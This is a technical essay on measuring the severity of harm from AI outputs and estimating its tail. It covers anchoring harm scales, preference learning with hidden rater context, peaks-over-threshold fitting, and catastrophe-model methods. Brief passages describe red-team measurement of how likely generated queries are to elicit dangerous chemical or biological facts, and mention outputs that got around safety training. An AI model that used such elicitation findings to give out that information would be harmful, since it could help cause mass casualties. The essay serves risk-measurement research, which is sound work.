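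Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2012), in *The Risks We Dread*, told separate groups of people that a disease would kill 10, 100 or 1,000 people in their town within a week, and asked how afraid they would be on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first experiment, average fear was 1.4 points higher for 100 deaths than for 10, but about the same for 1,000 as for 100. The pattern was the same for a factory accident and an earthquake. Other participants said how many deaths would make them maximally afraid, and their median answer was 100. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero suggest that people most dread losing a group about the size of their circle of family, friends and colleagues.

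Participants could tell the numbers apart. Their ratings of 1,000 as a plain number were clearly higher than those of 100, and they expected to be more upset by losing 1,000 euros than 100. Some of the fear experiments were small, with 30 people split among three groups. Their null results for 100 against 1,000 deaths are weak individually, but more convincing because they were repeated across experiments.

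If a cost model's scores followed the same pattern as fear, outputs that kill 100 and 1,000 people would get the same score, and no harm function could separate them afterwards. Each participant in the fear experiments saw only one number. Pairwise comparison should do better when the judge sees both death tolls, since almost anyone will call 1,000 deaths worse than 100. But judges of AI outputs rarely see a death toll at all, so they have to rely on an impression of severity, as the participants in the fear experiments did.

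Measuring harm in money does not solve the problem, at least when people state amounts for different numbers of lives. In *Diminished neural responses for greater numbers of lives at risk* (Campbell-Meiklejohn and Cutler, 2026), 25 people imagined being a British minister who could spend up to £100,000 on each of several flood-protection projects. They allocated an average of £13,175 to save one life in Britain, £2,972 per life to save five, and £7.04 per life to save 10,812. Total spending rose with the logarithm of the number of lives, as Fechner's law predicts.

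The £100,000 limit explains some of this, because paying £13,175 for each of 10,812 lives would cost £142 million. It can't explain much of the fall between one life and five, because only two or three people chose the maximum there. A developer who read the amounts as harm would conclude that 10,812 deaths are about six times as bad as one. If the purpose is to count deaths, that ratio is too low by a factor of nearly 1,900. The willingness-to-pay data that Whitfill and Slocum collected for everyday chatbot answers would not reveal such an error.

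Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, tested the popular claim that people respond more strongly to one victim than to many. In two studies with 924 and 1,085 participants, they found no significant difference between charitable appeals about an individual and appeals about a group or millions. This is evidence against the claim that large numbers make people care less, but it is still a problem for building a harm scale, because people who respond similarly to one victim and to millions are not registering scale. Hart and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people supported public policies more after reading about many victims, so the effect of victim numbers seems to depend on what people are asked.

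For the upper anchors, then, giving judges a number is safer than asking them to estimate one by intuition. If the developer has defined harm as deaths, an outcome with 1,000 deaths does ten times the harm of one with 100, whether or not it feels that way to anyone. People's values matter only when the developer must combine deaths with losses of money, privacy or political freedom.

### Text and its consequences

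A cost model scores text, but an anchor of 1,000 deaths is an outcome. Many AI harm scales instead use text as the anchor at both ends. In *PluriHarms* (2026), people rated prompts from 0 to 100, where the example for 0 was a question about the weather in Seattle and the example for 100 was a question about how to traffic children across borders. Their ratings correlated at 0.59 with the harm level the researchers had intended. This scale can measure how harmful a prompt seems, but no prompt can score above 100 however many people it might hurt, and neither example has a known consequence.

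Disability weights show how much the wording of a description can matter, even when judges are asked about consequences. Haagsma and colleagues revised some of the GBD descriptions, including the one for profound hearing loss. Its weight rose from 0.031 in the GBD study to 0.235 in theirs, though the change of respondents may have contributed. In the 2024 Dutch study, severe dementia got a lower weight than moderate dementia, and profound intellectual disability got a lower weight than severe. Haagsma and Charalampous think the public probably did not fully understand what life with some of these conditions involves. A layperson who reads a page of synthesis instructions probably understands even less about the consequences of using them.

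The same text can also have different consequences. Suppose 1,000 users receive the same output recommending a wrong drug dose. One dies, and the other 999 ignore it. The expected harm per output is 0.001 deaths. If the developer reads about the death in a newspaper and anchors the scale by assigning that output a harm of one death, the anchor is 1,000 times too high.

This variation can change the tail as well as the average. Suppose harm is e^(κS)·R, where R depends on who reads the output and how far it spreads, and is independent of the score S. If e^(κS) has a tail index of 0.5 and R has one of 0.8, their product has a tail index of 0.8, because the factor with the heavier tail determines how often the largest harms occur. The tail estimated from a cost model's scores would then be wrong even if the model scored every text perfectly.

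### Harms that only some raters recognize

Developers usually pool many raters' judgements, which creates a different problem when only a few raters can see a harm. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the model trained on that judgement. It includes the rater's identity, expertise and instructions.

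They illustrate it with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most users benefit slightly, but the students who need the grant lose a great deal.

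Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases, if every pair is equally likely to be compared and data are unlimited, a Bradley–Terry model's learned scores rank items in the same order as their Borda counts. An item's Borda count is its average probability of winning a comparison with the other items. It depends on how many raters prefer the item, not on how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose raters compare a wrong drug dose, a rude remark and a harmless answer, and all of them give the remark a harm of 1. A tenth of the raters are pharmacists, who correctly give the dose a harm of 1,000. The rest think the dose is harmless, so they choose at random between it and the harmless answer. Raters then call the dose worse than the remark 10% of the time and worse than the harmless answer 55% of the time, for an average of 32.5%. They call the remark worse than the dose 90% of the time and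 worse than the harmless answer every time, for an average of 95%. The learned score therefore ranks the remark as more harmful than the dose, although the average harm that raters see in the dose is 100 times larger. The comparisons would be the same if the pharmacists thought the dose would kill a million people.

Even correctly placed anchors can't fix this failure, because they rely on the judges' order being right. Health researchers have met a version of this problem. According to *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health*, a household survey in Cape Town produced disability weights that differed significantly from the universal GBD set, so pooled weights may misrepresent particular communities.

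Siththaranjan and colleagues propose training a model to predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, and the model detected the conflict without labels for the two groups. A cautious selection rule that penalised wide distributions also made the preference model much less likely to favour responses that had got around safety training.

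For harm, a developer could use the upper end of each output's distribution, or send outputs with wide distributions to specialists. Specialist review seems better, because a wide distribution doesn't show which raters are right. The same disagreement can come from a few pharmacists who spot a fatal dose or a few careless raters who misread a harmless answer. Neither option helps if no rater in the pool recognizes the harm.

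### Trade-offs, experts and outcome records

*AI Harmonics* (2025) uses only the order of harms, on the grounds that annotators may agree that bodily harm is worse than financial loss but not on how much worse. This is reasonable for ranking risks, but it leaves the tail index and the CVaR undefined. A developer who needs them has to get the sizes of the harms from another source.

Trade-off questions are the most direct extension of pairwise comparison. A developer can ask people how many outputs of one kind would be as bad as one output of another. If the answer is 10, the second kind does ten times the harm. Chaining five such comparisons would cover a factor of 100,000, but consistent errors multiply. If people say 7 whenever the true ratio is 10, the result after five comparisons is about 17,000, roughly a sixth of the true value.

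The GBD studies show that these questions are hard and that nobody has found an easy substitute. *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)* recounts how a small group of health professionals set the 1996 weights with questions that traded healthy people's lives against those of disabled people, a method critics later attacked. Yet *The global epidemiology and health burden of the autism spectrum*, which uses the GBD 2021 data, relies on weights anchored with population health equivalence questions. The answers discriminated better in the highly educated GBD 2010 web sample than among the European public, so a developer would do well to recruit careful respondents and check whether their answers change enough when the numbers do.

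Experts can estimate the consequences of outputs that have never caused a disaster. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to assign probabilities to five levels of severity for each of 24 risks. "Substantial" harm means 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of 1 to 100 million dollars. "Severe" harm extends to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm means more than a million deaths or a loss of more than 100 billion dollars. On average, the experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if organizations and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards.

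These levels are too coarse to anchor a tail, because "severe" covers everything from about 100 deaths to a million. They also imply inconsistent exchange rates between human harm and money. At the top of the "substantial" level, 99 casualties correspond to 100 million dollars, or about a million dollars each, while at the "catastrophic" threshold a death corresponds to 100,000 dollars. Saeri and colleagues warn that anchors for different kinds of harm may not match, and that the probabilities summarize expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

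Calibration questions can test such beliefs. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts give ranges for quantities the organizer already knows and for the unknown quantity of interest. A well-calibrated expert's 90% ranges should contain about nine of every ten true values. An expert whose ranges contain only five of ten is very probably overconfident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly about once in 600 attempts. The organizer then gives more weight to experts whose ranges are accurate and narrow.

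For AI harms to thousands of people, at least, the calibration questions would have to use events from other fields, such as past poisonings, cyberattacks and epidemics. Skill at estimating those harms may not carry over completely to AI, but it is still better evidence than seniority or confidence. The developer can also use the ranges to attach an error to each upper anchor.

Records of actual outcomes, including insurers' loss data, can provide anchors without guesswork. The records must include outputs that did no damage, or the anchors will be too high, as in the wrong-dose example. The main limitation is that records are plentiful for small harms and scarce for large ones, so they mostly provide anchors for the bottom of the scale.

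Outcome records therefore suit the lower anchors and calibrated experts the upper ones, with a wider margin of error for the experts' estimates. The developer can test the harm function by leaving out the highest anchor based on records, fitting the function to the lower ones, and checking its prediction against the omitted anchor. In the example with anchors at 0, 2 and 4, a line fitted to the first two predicts 100 deaths at a score of 4. If the records show 400, harm rises faster than the fitted line, and the prediction of 10,000 deaths at a score of 8 is probably too low.

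## Fitting the tail with peaks-over-threshold

Suppose a developer has anchored the scale and can assign a severity, with some error, to every output in a sample. The sample probably still lacks the worst outputs the system will produce in use, because the system will produce far more outputs in use than any sample contains. Peaks-over-threshold is the standard way to extrapolate to them. It fits a curve only to the severities above a high threshold, then uses that curve to estimate the probability of outputs more severe than any in the sample.

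### The theorem and its conditions

Consider a light bulb that has already burned for a very long time, and ask how much longer it will last. De Haan and Balkema (1974), in *Residual life time at great age*, and Pickands (1975), in *Statistical Inference Using Extreme Order Statistics*, found that the answer has nearly the same form for most distributions of lifetimes. The same result applies to losses. If X is a loss and u a high threshold, the excess over u approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

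P(X > u + x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

When ξ is zero, the right-hand side becomes e^(−x/σ). The scale parameter σ has the same unit as the loss and sets the size of a typical excess. The tail index ξ determines how quickly larger excesses become rare. If σ is one million dollars, the chance that an excess is over 10 million is one in 36 for ξ = 0.5 and one in 22,000 for ξ = 0. For ξ = −0.5 the chance is zero, because a negative ξ limits the excess to at most −σ/ξ, which is two million dollars here. The average excess is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1, and infinite otherwise.

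The theorem is useful for the same reason as the central limit theorem, which lets people use the normal distribution for averages without knowing the distribution of the data. But it requires, roughly, that the tail settle into a regular shape as the threshold rises. According to Pickands, all common continuous distributions meet this condition. A tail that falls as slowly as 1/log x does not, and neither does a harm grade that takes only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3.

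The theorem also doesn't specify how high the threshold has to be. For normally distributed data the limit is ξ = 0, but Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, point out that the data approach it so slowly that ξ is negative in practice. The value of ξ that best fits the curve locally is about −0.20 at the level that 5% of observations exceed, and still −0.08 at the level that one in 1,000 exceeds.

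Finally, the usual way of fitting the curve assumes independent observations. Belzile and Davison found in simulations that correlation between successive observations badly biases the extrapolated levels unless the analyst allows for it. AI outputs can be correlated, for example when a trick for bypassing safety training spreads online and thousands of people use it in the same week. A common remedy is to keep only the largest observation from each cluster of correlated observations.

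### A worked example

This example uses fire insurance losses because no comparable record of AI harms exists. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, analysed Danish losses from 1980 to 1990.

1. Choose the variable. McNeil used the total loss from each fire, in millions of kroner adjusted for inflation. There were 2,156 losses above one million.
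2. Choose a threshold. For each candidate threshold, McNeil calculated the average excess over it. If the generalized Pareto distribution fits, a plot of these averages is a straight line with slope ξ/(1 − ξ). The plot straightened at around 10 million, which 109 losses exceeded.
3. Fit the curve. The values that made the 109 excesses most probable were ξ = 0.50 and σ = 6.98.
4. Check stability. If the curve is right above one threshold, it is right above every higher threshold with the same ξ, so refitting should give similar answers.
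5. Extrapolate. If a share p of losses exceeds u, the loss that one in m exceeds is u + (σ/ξ)·[(m·p)^ξ − 1].

Here p is 109/2,156, or 0.051. For m = 1,000 the formula gives 10 + 14.0 × (50.6^0.497 − 1), or about 95 million kroner. With 196 losses a year, a one-in-1,000 loss happens about every five years and a one-in-10,000 loss about every 51 years. Statisticians call the sizes of these losses the 5-year and 51-year return levels.

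The standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√n for n exceedances. With 109 exceedances it is 0.14, so the 95% interval for ξ runs from 0.22 to 0.78. The intervals for the losses account for errors in both parameters and are calculated on a log scale because large errors are more likely to be upward. The 95% interval is roughly 55 to 160 million for the one-in-1,000 loss and roughly 100 to 900 million for the one-in-10,000 loss.

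These intervals assume that 10 million was the right threshold. McNeil's results at other thresholds were:

| Threshold (million kroner) | Exceedances | ξ | One-in-1,000 loss | One-in-10,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 532 | 0.67 | 129 | 603 |
| 4 | 362 | 0.72 | 147 | 770 |
| 5 | 254 | 0.63 | 122 | 524 |
| 10 | 109 | 0.50 | 95 | 306 |
| 20 | 36 | 0.68 | 103 | 477 |

A single observation can matter as much as the threshold. When McNeil removed the largest loss, 263 million, ξ fell to 0.39 and the one-in-10,000 loss fell from 306 to 201 million. When he kept it and added an invented loss of 350 million, ξ rose to 0.60 and the one-in-10,000 loss rose to 469 million. For AI harm, one disputed judgement about whether a system caused a disaster could therefore change the estimated tail by half.

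### Choosing the threshold

A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary observations to which the theorem doesn't apply, while a high threshold leaves few observations and so a large random error. Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. They conclude that there is no "correct threshold" because most distributions change gradually from bulk to tail.

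They do rule out some habits in principle, such as always using the top 5%, because as the sample grows, the number of exceedances should rise while their share of the data falls. They also suggest that fitting the curve at all takes at least about 20 exceedances, and fitting it well may require more.

The choice of threshold matters more the further one extrapolates. Belzile and Davison applied 14 procedures to summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016. The thresholds ranged from 13.6 to 53.1 millimetres and ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, yet the estimated 100-year return level only ranged from 108 to 125 millimetres. The record covers more than 100 years, so estimating that level required little extrapolation. A developer who has 10,000 test outputs and wants to estimate the worst output in a billion would have to extrapolate much further.

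A second group of 21 procedures gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 millimetres. Most of them use Hill's estimator, which takes the ratio of each exceedance to the threshold and averages the logarithms of these ratios. It can only give a positive ξ, so a developer who uses it is assuming a heavy tail.

*Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) notes that analysts usually treat the chosen threshold as known when they calculate return levels, so their intervals are too narrow. A developer should at least report the estimates across a range of thresholds, as in the table above. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026) explain in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference* that standard scores for ranking forecasts can hardly separate distributions with different tail indices, which makes them a poor substitute.

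McNeil thought the choice of threshold should also depend on the purpose. An insurer that would rather charge too much than too little might use the threshold of 4 million, although the curve fits better above 10 million. The same reasoning applies to a safety limit, provided the developer discloses the cautious choice and doesn't present the result as a best estimate.

### Tail indices of toxicity scores

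*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether ξ reveals a difference between language models that simpler statistics miss. The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo (12B). Each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that can lead to offensive text. The Detoxify classifier then estimated the probability that each completion was toxic.

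Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five gates that a pair of models has to pass:

1. Their mean scores are practically equal. The 95% interval for the difference has to lie within 0.10 of zero.
2. Their averages over the worst 10% of outputs are practically equal, with the interval within 0.20 of zero.
3. Each model has at least 500 exceedances.
4. A goodness-of-fit test, the Anderson–Darling test, does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution for either model.
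5. Each model's ξ changes by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves up or down by two percentage points.

A pair that passes all five gates counts as different in tail shape if the 95% intervals for ξ don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10. The first two gates require equivalence, not just the absence of a significant difference, which is sensible because almost any two models will show no significant difference in a small sample.

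Zhou also calculated how many exceedances each model needs for a standard test with 5% significance and 80% power to detect a given difference Δ in ξ:

n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

When ξ is near zero, detecting a difference in ξ of 0.20 between two models takes about 390 exceedances per model. A difference of 0.10 takes about 1,570, and 0.05 takes about 6,280. With a threshold at the top 5%, getting 1,570 exceedances requires 31,400 prompts, slightly more than Zhou used. Heavier tails require more exceedances, and at ξ = 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 3,500 per model.

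The effective sample size of exceedances from red-team prompts can be much smaller than their count. It equals the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. In the earlier red-team example, a single severe output from an ordinary prompt would outweigh all 500 from risky prompts combined and cut the effective sample size from 500 to about 2.

The gates screened out three apparent discoveries. One came from a pilot study in which Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent words inside Qwen. With 2,000 prompts per condition, ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with a moderate amount, a difference of 0.28. The goodness-of-fit test passed, but with only 100 exceedances per condition, the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, so the result could easily be due to chance. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

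Another false positive was a heavy tail on the probability scale. With the threshold at the top 5%, the four models had ξ between 0.91 and 1.21, which would imply an infinite or nearly infinite mean. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so their true tail can't be this heavy. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the fit for three of the models, and when Zhou raised the threshold to the top 1%, Mistral-Nemo's ξ fell to −1.01.

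Zhou then converted every probability s to its logit, log(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper limit. With the threshold at the top 1%, the four estimates lay between −0.18 and 0.00, and the fit passed for all the models. The drop from about 1 to about 0 is probably mostly an effect of the logit, but not entirely, because the threshold changed too.

Zhou compared all six pairs of models on the logit scale at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. The last false positive appeared only at the top 3%, where Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B passed the first four gates and differed in ξ by 0.139, with intervals that didn't overlap. The stability gate rejected the result because Qwen's ξ changed too much when the threshold moved. Someone who tried only the top 3% could have mistaken the difference for a real one and published it.

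In the final comparison, at the top 1%, no pair showed a difference in tail shape. Five of the six pairs failed the equivalence gates, leaving only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B admissible. Their estimates differed by 0.095, just under the required minimum of 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Zhou concludes only that this pair showed no difference above the minimum, not that none exists. In simulations, the pass rule detected a true difference of 0.10 only 46% of the time, but one of 0.15 about 90% of the time with 1,500 exceedances.

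Even this conclusion seems a little strong. At the top 1%, 30,000 prompts leave about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the 500 the third gate requires. By Zhou's formula, 300 exceedances are enough to detect a difference of about 0.23. The study is therefore much better evidence that tail-shape claims are easy to get wrong than that these models have the same tail shape.

Zhou also notes that the study used one set of prompts and four models, and that the gates have never let through a genuine difference on real data. The switch to logits and the choice of the top 1% came after results had been seen. Both changes made it harder to find a difference here, but a researcher who wanted to find one could make similar changes that made it easier.

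Zhou also rescored the same completions by how improbable their words were under a language model, a measure with no upper limit. The goodness-of-fit test rejected the curve for every model at every threshold tried. The highest scores belonged to stray computer code, website boilerplate and odd instructions, which have little in common with the rest of the text or with each other. A cost model's highest scores may be a similar mixture, with weapons advice, medical errors and slurs each following its own curve.

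### Why the logit changed ξ

Zhou calls the logit estimates the true tail shape. They are the tail shape of the logits, but the same outputs have a different ξ on other scales. Suppose the logits L have an exponential tail, with P(L > z) = C·e^(−z). Converting them back to probabilities gives

P(S > s) = C·(1 − s)/s

For small s this is nearly C/s, a power law with ξ = 1. For s near 1 it is nearly C·(1 − s), which has an upper limit and ξ = −1. So the same set of outputs gives ξ = 0 on the logit scale, about 1 on the probability scale with a low threshold, and about −1 on the probability scale with a high threshold. These values are close to Zhou's.

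Zhou attributes the heavy-tail estimates to the upper limit on probabilities. That limit explains the ξ estimate of −1.01, but it should lower ξ, so the estimates near 1 more likely come from the many small probabilities, which grow almost exponentially with the logit.

The developer can't use goodness of fit to decide which scale is right. If the same logits are converted to odds, e^L, the tail is an exact power law with ξ = 1, and the generalized Pareto distribution fits the odds as well as it fits the logits. The logit is still the better choice for comparing models on this classifier, because estimates on the logit scale depend less on the threshold.

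Neither estimate is the tail index of harm. If harm grows as e^(κL), its tail index is κ/λ, as derived earlier, and the toxicity scores don't determine κ. Detoxify estimates the probability that a text is toxic, not how bad the text is. Three of Mistral-Nemo's completions scored within 0.003 of each other: a fictional threat of murder, a football fan's rant about a losing season, and a quarrel on a bus.

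### Forecasting a quantity with a natural unit

The problem of scale is much smaller when the variable has its own unit. Jones and colleagues studied a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to that query shows a particular behaviour. A probability of 0.01 means one response in 100, whoever measures it. They wanted to predict the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of queries from a test of 100 to 1,000 queries.

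Their Gumbel-tail method works as follows:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper or lower limit.
3. Assume that the scores have an exponential tail. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score is then a straight line in that score. (The Gumbel distribution, after which the method is named, describes the largest value in a big sample from such a tail.)
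4. Fit the line to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to rarer queries and convert the scores back to probabilities.

Suppose the fitted line gives the one-in-100 query a probability of one in a million and the one-in-1,000 query a probability of one in 10,000. Because the line is straight in ψ, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same factor, here 4/6. The exponent of ten therefore goes from −6 to −4, then to −2.67 and −1.78. The forecast is about 0.002 for the worst of 10,000 queries and 0.017 for the worst of 100,000. If the developer had multiplied p by 100 at each step, the forecast would be 1 for 100,000 queries and above 1 for a million, which is impossible for a probability.

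Assuming an exponential tail means setting ξ to zero on the ψ scale instead of estimating it. With ten exceedances there is little alternative, since the standard error of ξ would be about 0.3. The developer can check this assumption, unlike those of a cost model. If the line is wrong, the forecasts will not match the probabilities measured on a larger set of queries.

Jones and colleagues did that check for questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the main experiments measured the probability that a query would elicit one specific sentence that gives away a key fact. The baseline was a log-normal model, which fits a normal distribution to all the ψ scores and so extrapolates from the bulk.

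| | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for the worst query, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |
| Average error for the share of queries above a set probability, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Average error for the chance of at least one bad response, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The share of underestimates may be the most important row, because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method errs more often in the safer direction, but it is still biased. Its average error is also large, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. For the average error to reach 1.7, the other 28% must have been off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average.

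Increasing the test size from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the Gumbel-tail method's average worst-query error by 0.68 powers of ten, compared with 0.08 for the log-normal model. This difference would be expected if the log-normal model's main fault is its shape, which more data from the bulk of the distribution can't fix.

Measuring the probability of one exact sentence misses responses that reveal the same fact in other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled each query repeatedly and counted any response that contained a key term. The average error for the worst query was only 0.17 powers of ten. When the highest probability was below 0.5 in the test but above 0.5 in the larger set, the method predicted this 75% of the time. Elicitation probabilities were much higher in this experiment, which left less room for large errors on a log scale.

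Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggested using importance sampling to reduce it. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* follows this suggestion, applying extreme value theory to query-level probabilities estimated by importance sampling. It reports reliable forecasts of the chance that the worst query in an unseen batch exceeds a given probability.

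Jones and colleagues assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They tested their method on larger numbers of queries, but not on different kinds. People who want dangerous information will change their wording in response to refusals, and new uses of a model bring new kinds of questions. The largest sets also had at most 100,000 distinct queries per substance, so a forecast for a billion queries relies on the line staying straight over a further factor of 10,000.

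The forecasts also leave out severity, because they cover only whether each behaviour occurs. A developer who multiplies the forecast frequency by an average harm per response gets the expected total harm, but not the chance of a single incident that kills 50 people.

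## Building severity from events, exposure and losses

To estimate the chance of an incident that kills 50 people, a developer has to combine how often harmful behaviour occurs with how much damage it does, and there may be no past incident of that size to learn from. Insurers have the same problem with hurricanes and earthquakes. Many used to extrapolate from past losses, but now they simulate the disasters and calculate what each would cost.

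### Hurricane Andrew

The change followed Hurricane Andrew, which struck south Florida in August 1992. Until then the largest insured loss from a US disaster was about $4 billion, from Hurricane Hugo in 1989. According to The Actuary's *Insights* (2025), insurers commonly estimated the worst loss they might face by doubling the largest past loss, which gave $8 billion.

Within hours of the storm's arrival, AIR Worldwide, a small Boston firm that built computer models of hurricanes, estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion. Churney and Ma (2012), who worked for AIR, recall that most of the industry didn't believe it. Months later, the final tally was $15.5 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018) puts the number of insurers that became insolvent at nine, while Churney and Ma put it at 11.

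The doubling rule failed because past losses depended on what was in each storm's path. Clark (1992), in *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, pointed out that Andrew's top winds were nearly the same as Hugo's. But Hugo hit the coast of South Carolina, while Andrew hit Dade County, which had more than half as many people as the whole state of South Carolina. Population density on the southeast Atlantic coast had also risen by 75% between 1970 and 1990, so older losses came from a time when fewer people lived there.

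The $13 billion estimate is limited evidence for modelling because AIR made it when forecasters already knew the storm's path and strength. It tested the conversion of wind into losses, not the probability of such a storm, and it was 16% below the final tally. AIR's pre-Andrew catalogue of simulated storms is more impressive in one respect, because it included Florida hurricanes that would cost more than $40 billion, ten times the largest loss then on record. One real storm can't show whether the catalogue's probabilities were right, but an insurer who had read it would not have treated $8 billion as the maximum possible loss.

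### From simulated events to a curve

The American Academy of Actuaries describes four parts that most catastrophe models share:

1. Events. The model generates thousands of possible storms, each with a probability per year.
2. Intensity. For each storm, it calculates the conditions at each location, such as the peak wind speed.
3. Damage. It converts the intensity into the share of a building's value that the storm destroys, given the building's construction.
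4. Financial loss. It applies the insurance terms to work out who pays how much.

Suppose a simulated storm brings winds of 120 miles an hour to a house worth $300,000. If such winds destroy 10% of the value of a house of that type on average, the model puts the damage at $30,000. If the owner pays the first $5,000, the insurer pays $25,000. The model repeats this for every property the insurer covers and adds up the results. The list of those properties, with their locations and values, is the exposure. Because the insurer enters its current list, the model calculates what each storm would cost today.

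The result is a table of events with probabilities and losses. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) gives a small example with five possible storms:

| Storm | Chance per year | Loss (millions) | Chance per year of a loss at least this large | Return period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15 | 0.30% | 333 |
| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8 | 0.90% | 111 |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5 | 1.99% | 50 |
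| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3 | 4.93% | 20 |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1 | 8.73% | 11 |

The chance that neither of the two worst storms occurs is 0.997 × 0.994, or about 0.991, so the chance of a loss of at least 8 million is 0.9%. The lower rows are calculated the same way. This calculation treats the storms as independent, although the example allows at most one storm a year. Under that rule, the probabilities would add up, and the last row would be 9% instead of 8.73%.

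An exceedance probability curve plots the yearly chance of a larger loss against the size of the loss. The return period is one divided by that chance. A 100-year loss therefore has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, and there is a 37% chance that a century passes without one.

Insurers draw the curve in two versions, one for the largest single loss in a year and one for the year's total. The two curves differ for system A, the first of the two imaginary AI systems from the beginning. It causes 1,000 harms of $1,000 each, so its yearly total is $1 million but its largest single loss is only $1,000. System B causes either one disaster or nothing, so its two curves are identical. The single-loss curve is the right one for California's definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident, while a developer who sets money aside for compensation needs the curve for the yearly total.

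### Calibrating the parts and the whole

Collins and Lowe explain in *A Macro Validation Dataset for U.S. Hurricane Models* how each step of a hurricane model is checked separately. Modellers can compare simulated landfalls with records that go back to 1871, simulated winds with measured ones, and predicted damage with insurance claims. Outsiders find it hard to tell from these checks how well the whole model fits. Collins and Lowe therefore estimated the insured losses from every hurricane that hit the mainland United States from 1900 to 1999, adjusted to the prices, property and insurance practices of 2000, so that anyone can compare a model's overall results with them.

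A recent model of German windstorms shows both kinds of check. Ery and Koch (2026), in *Design and pricing of a transparent parametric-modeled loss CAT bond*, built it for a bond that pays out after severe storms, and fitted the parts separately:

- Frequency came from the number of storms in each of 22 years. The average was about 4.5, but the counts varied too much for the usual Poisson distribution, so they used one with a larger spread.
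- Intensity came from the peak gusts of 100 storms in 95 zones. The fitted model allows a storm to hit neighbouring zones together.
- Damage came from the insured losses of 20 storms. In the best fit, the share of property value lost rose with the wind speed to the power of 7.8, and the formula explained 93% of the variation in losses.

Ery and Koch then combined these parts with the insured value of property in 2020 and simulated two million years. The average loss was about €0.9 billion a year, and the 100-year loss was €7.9 billion. The worst storm in the historical record, adjusted to 2020, cost €4.3 billion.

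Although the separate parts fitted reasonably well, the whole model underestimated the largest yearly losses. The observed losses still fell within the model's 95% range, but with only 22 years of data that range is so wide that this is weak evidence for the model. Ery and Koch also had too few data to test the full model on years they hadn't used to fit it. The steep damage curve may partly explain the underestimate, because a wind speed that is 5% too low makes the estimated damage a third too low.

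The damage curve also represents a storm only by its peak winds. It underestimated the loss from Friederike in 2018, perhaps because that storm hit a larger area, and overestimated the loss from Xavier in 2017, which crossed the country unusually fast.

Collins and Lowe list other things that hurricane models handle poorly. Repairs cost more when thousands of people need builders at once, governments intervene after a disaster, and insurers may end up paying for flood damage as well as wind damage. The frequency of landfalls may also change over time. As a rough illustration, they suggest that an error in the damage curve might throw off the expected loss by 20%, while an error in the landfall probability might throw it off by 200%. Rare events are difficult to model mainly because too few have been observed to estimate how often they happen.

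The losses that modellers treat as observed are partly estimates. For seven hurricanes in 1983 and 1985, the industry's standard estimates totalled $1.8 billion, while a survey of insurers found about $2.7 billion. A model that matched the standard estimates exactly would have understated the surveyed losses by about a third.

### The same structure for AI

A developer can divide AI harm in a similar way. The expected number of damaging events in a year is

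λ = N · q · a

where N is the number of outputs, q is the share that are dangerous, and a is the chance that someone acts on a dangerous output and causes damage. The remaining part is the distribution of the damage when that happens.

Suppose a system produces 10 billion outputs a year, one in 10 million is dangerous, and someone acts on one in 1,000 of those. The expected number of damaging events is then one a year. Suppose also that each event costs at least $1 million and that losses above this minimum follow a Pareto distribution. If events occur independently, the chance that the year's largest loss exceeds x million dollars is

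1 − e^(−λ·x^(−1/ξ))

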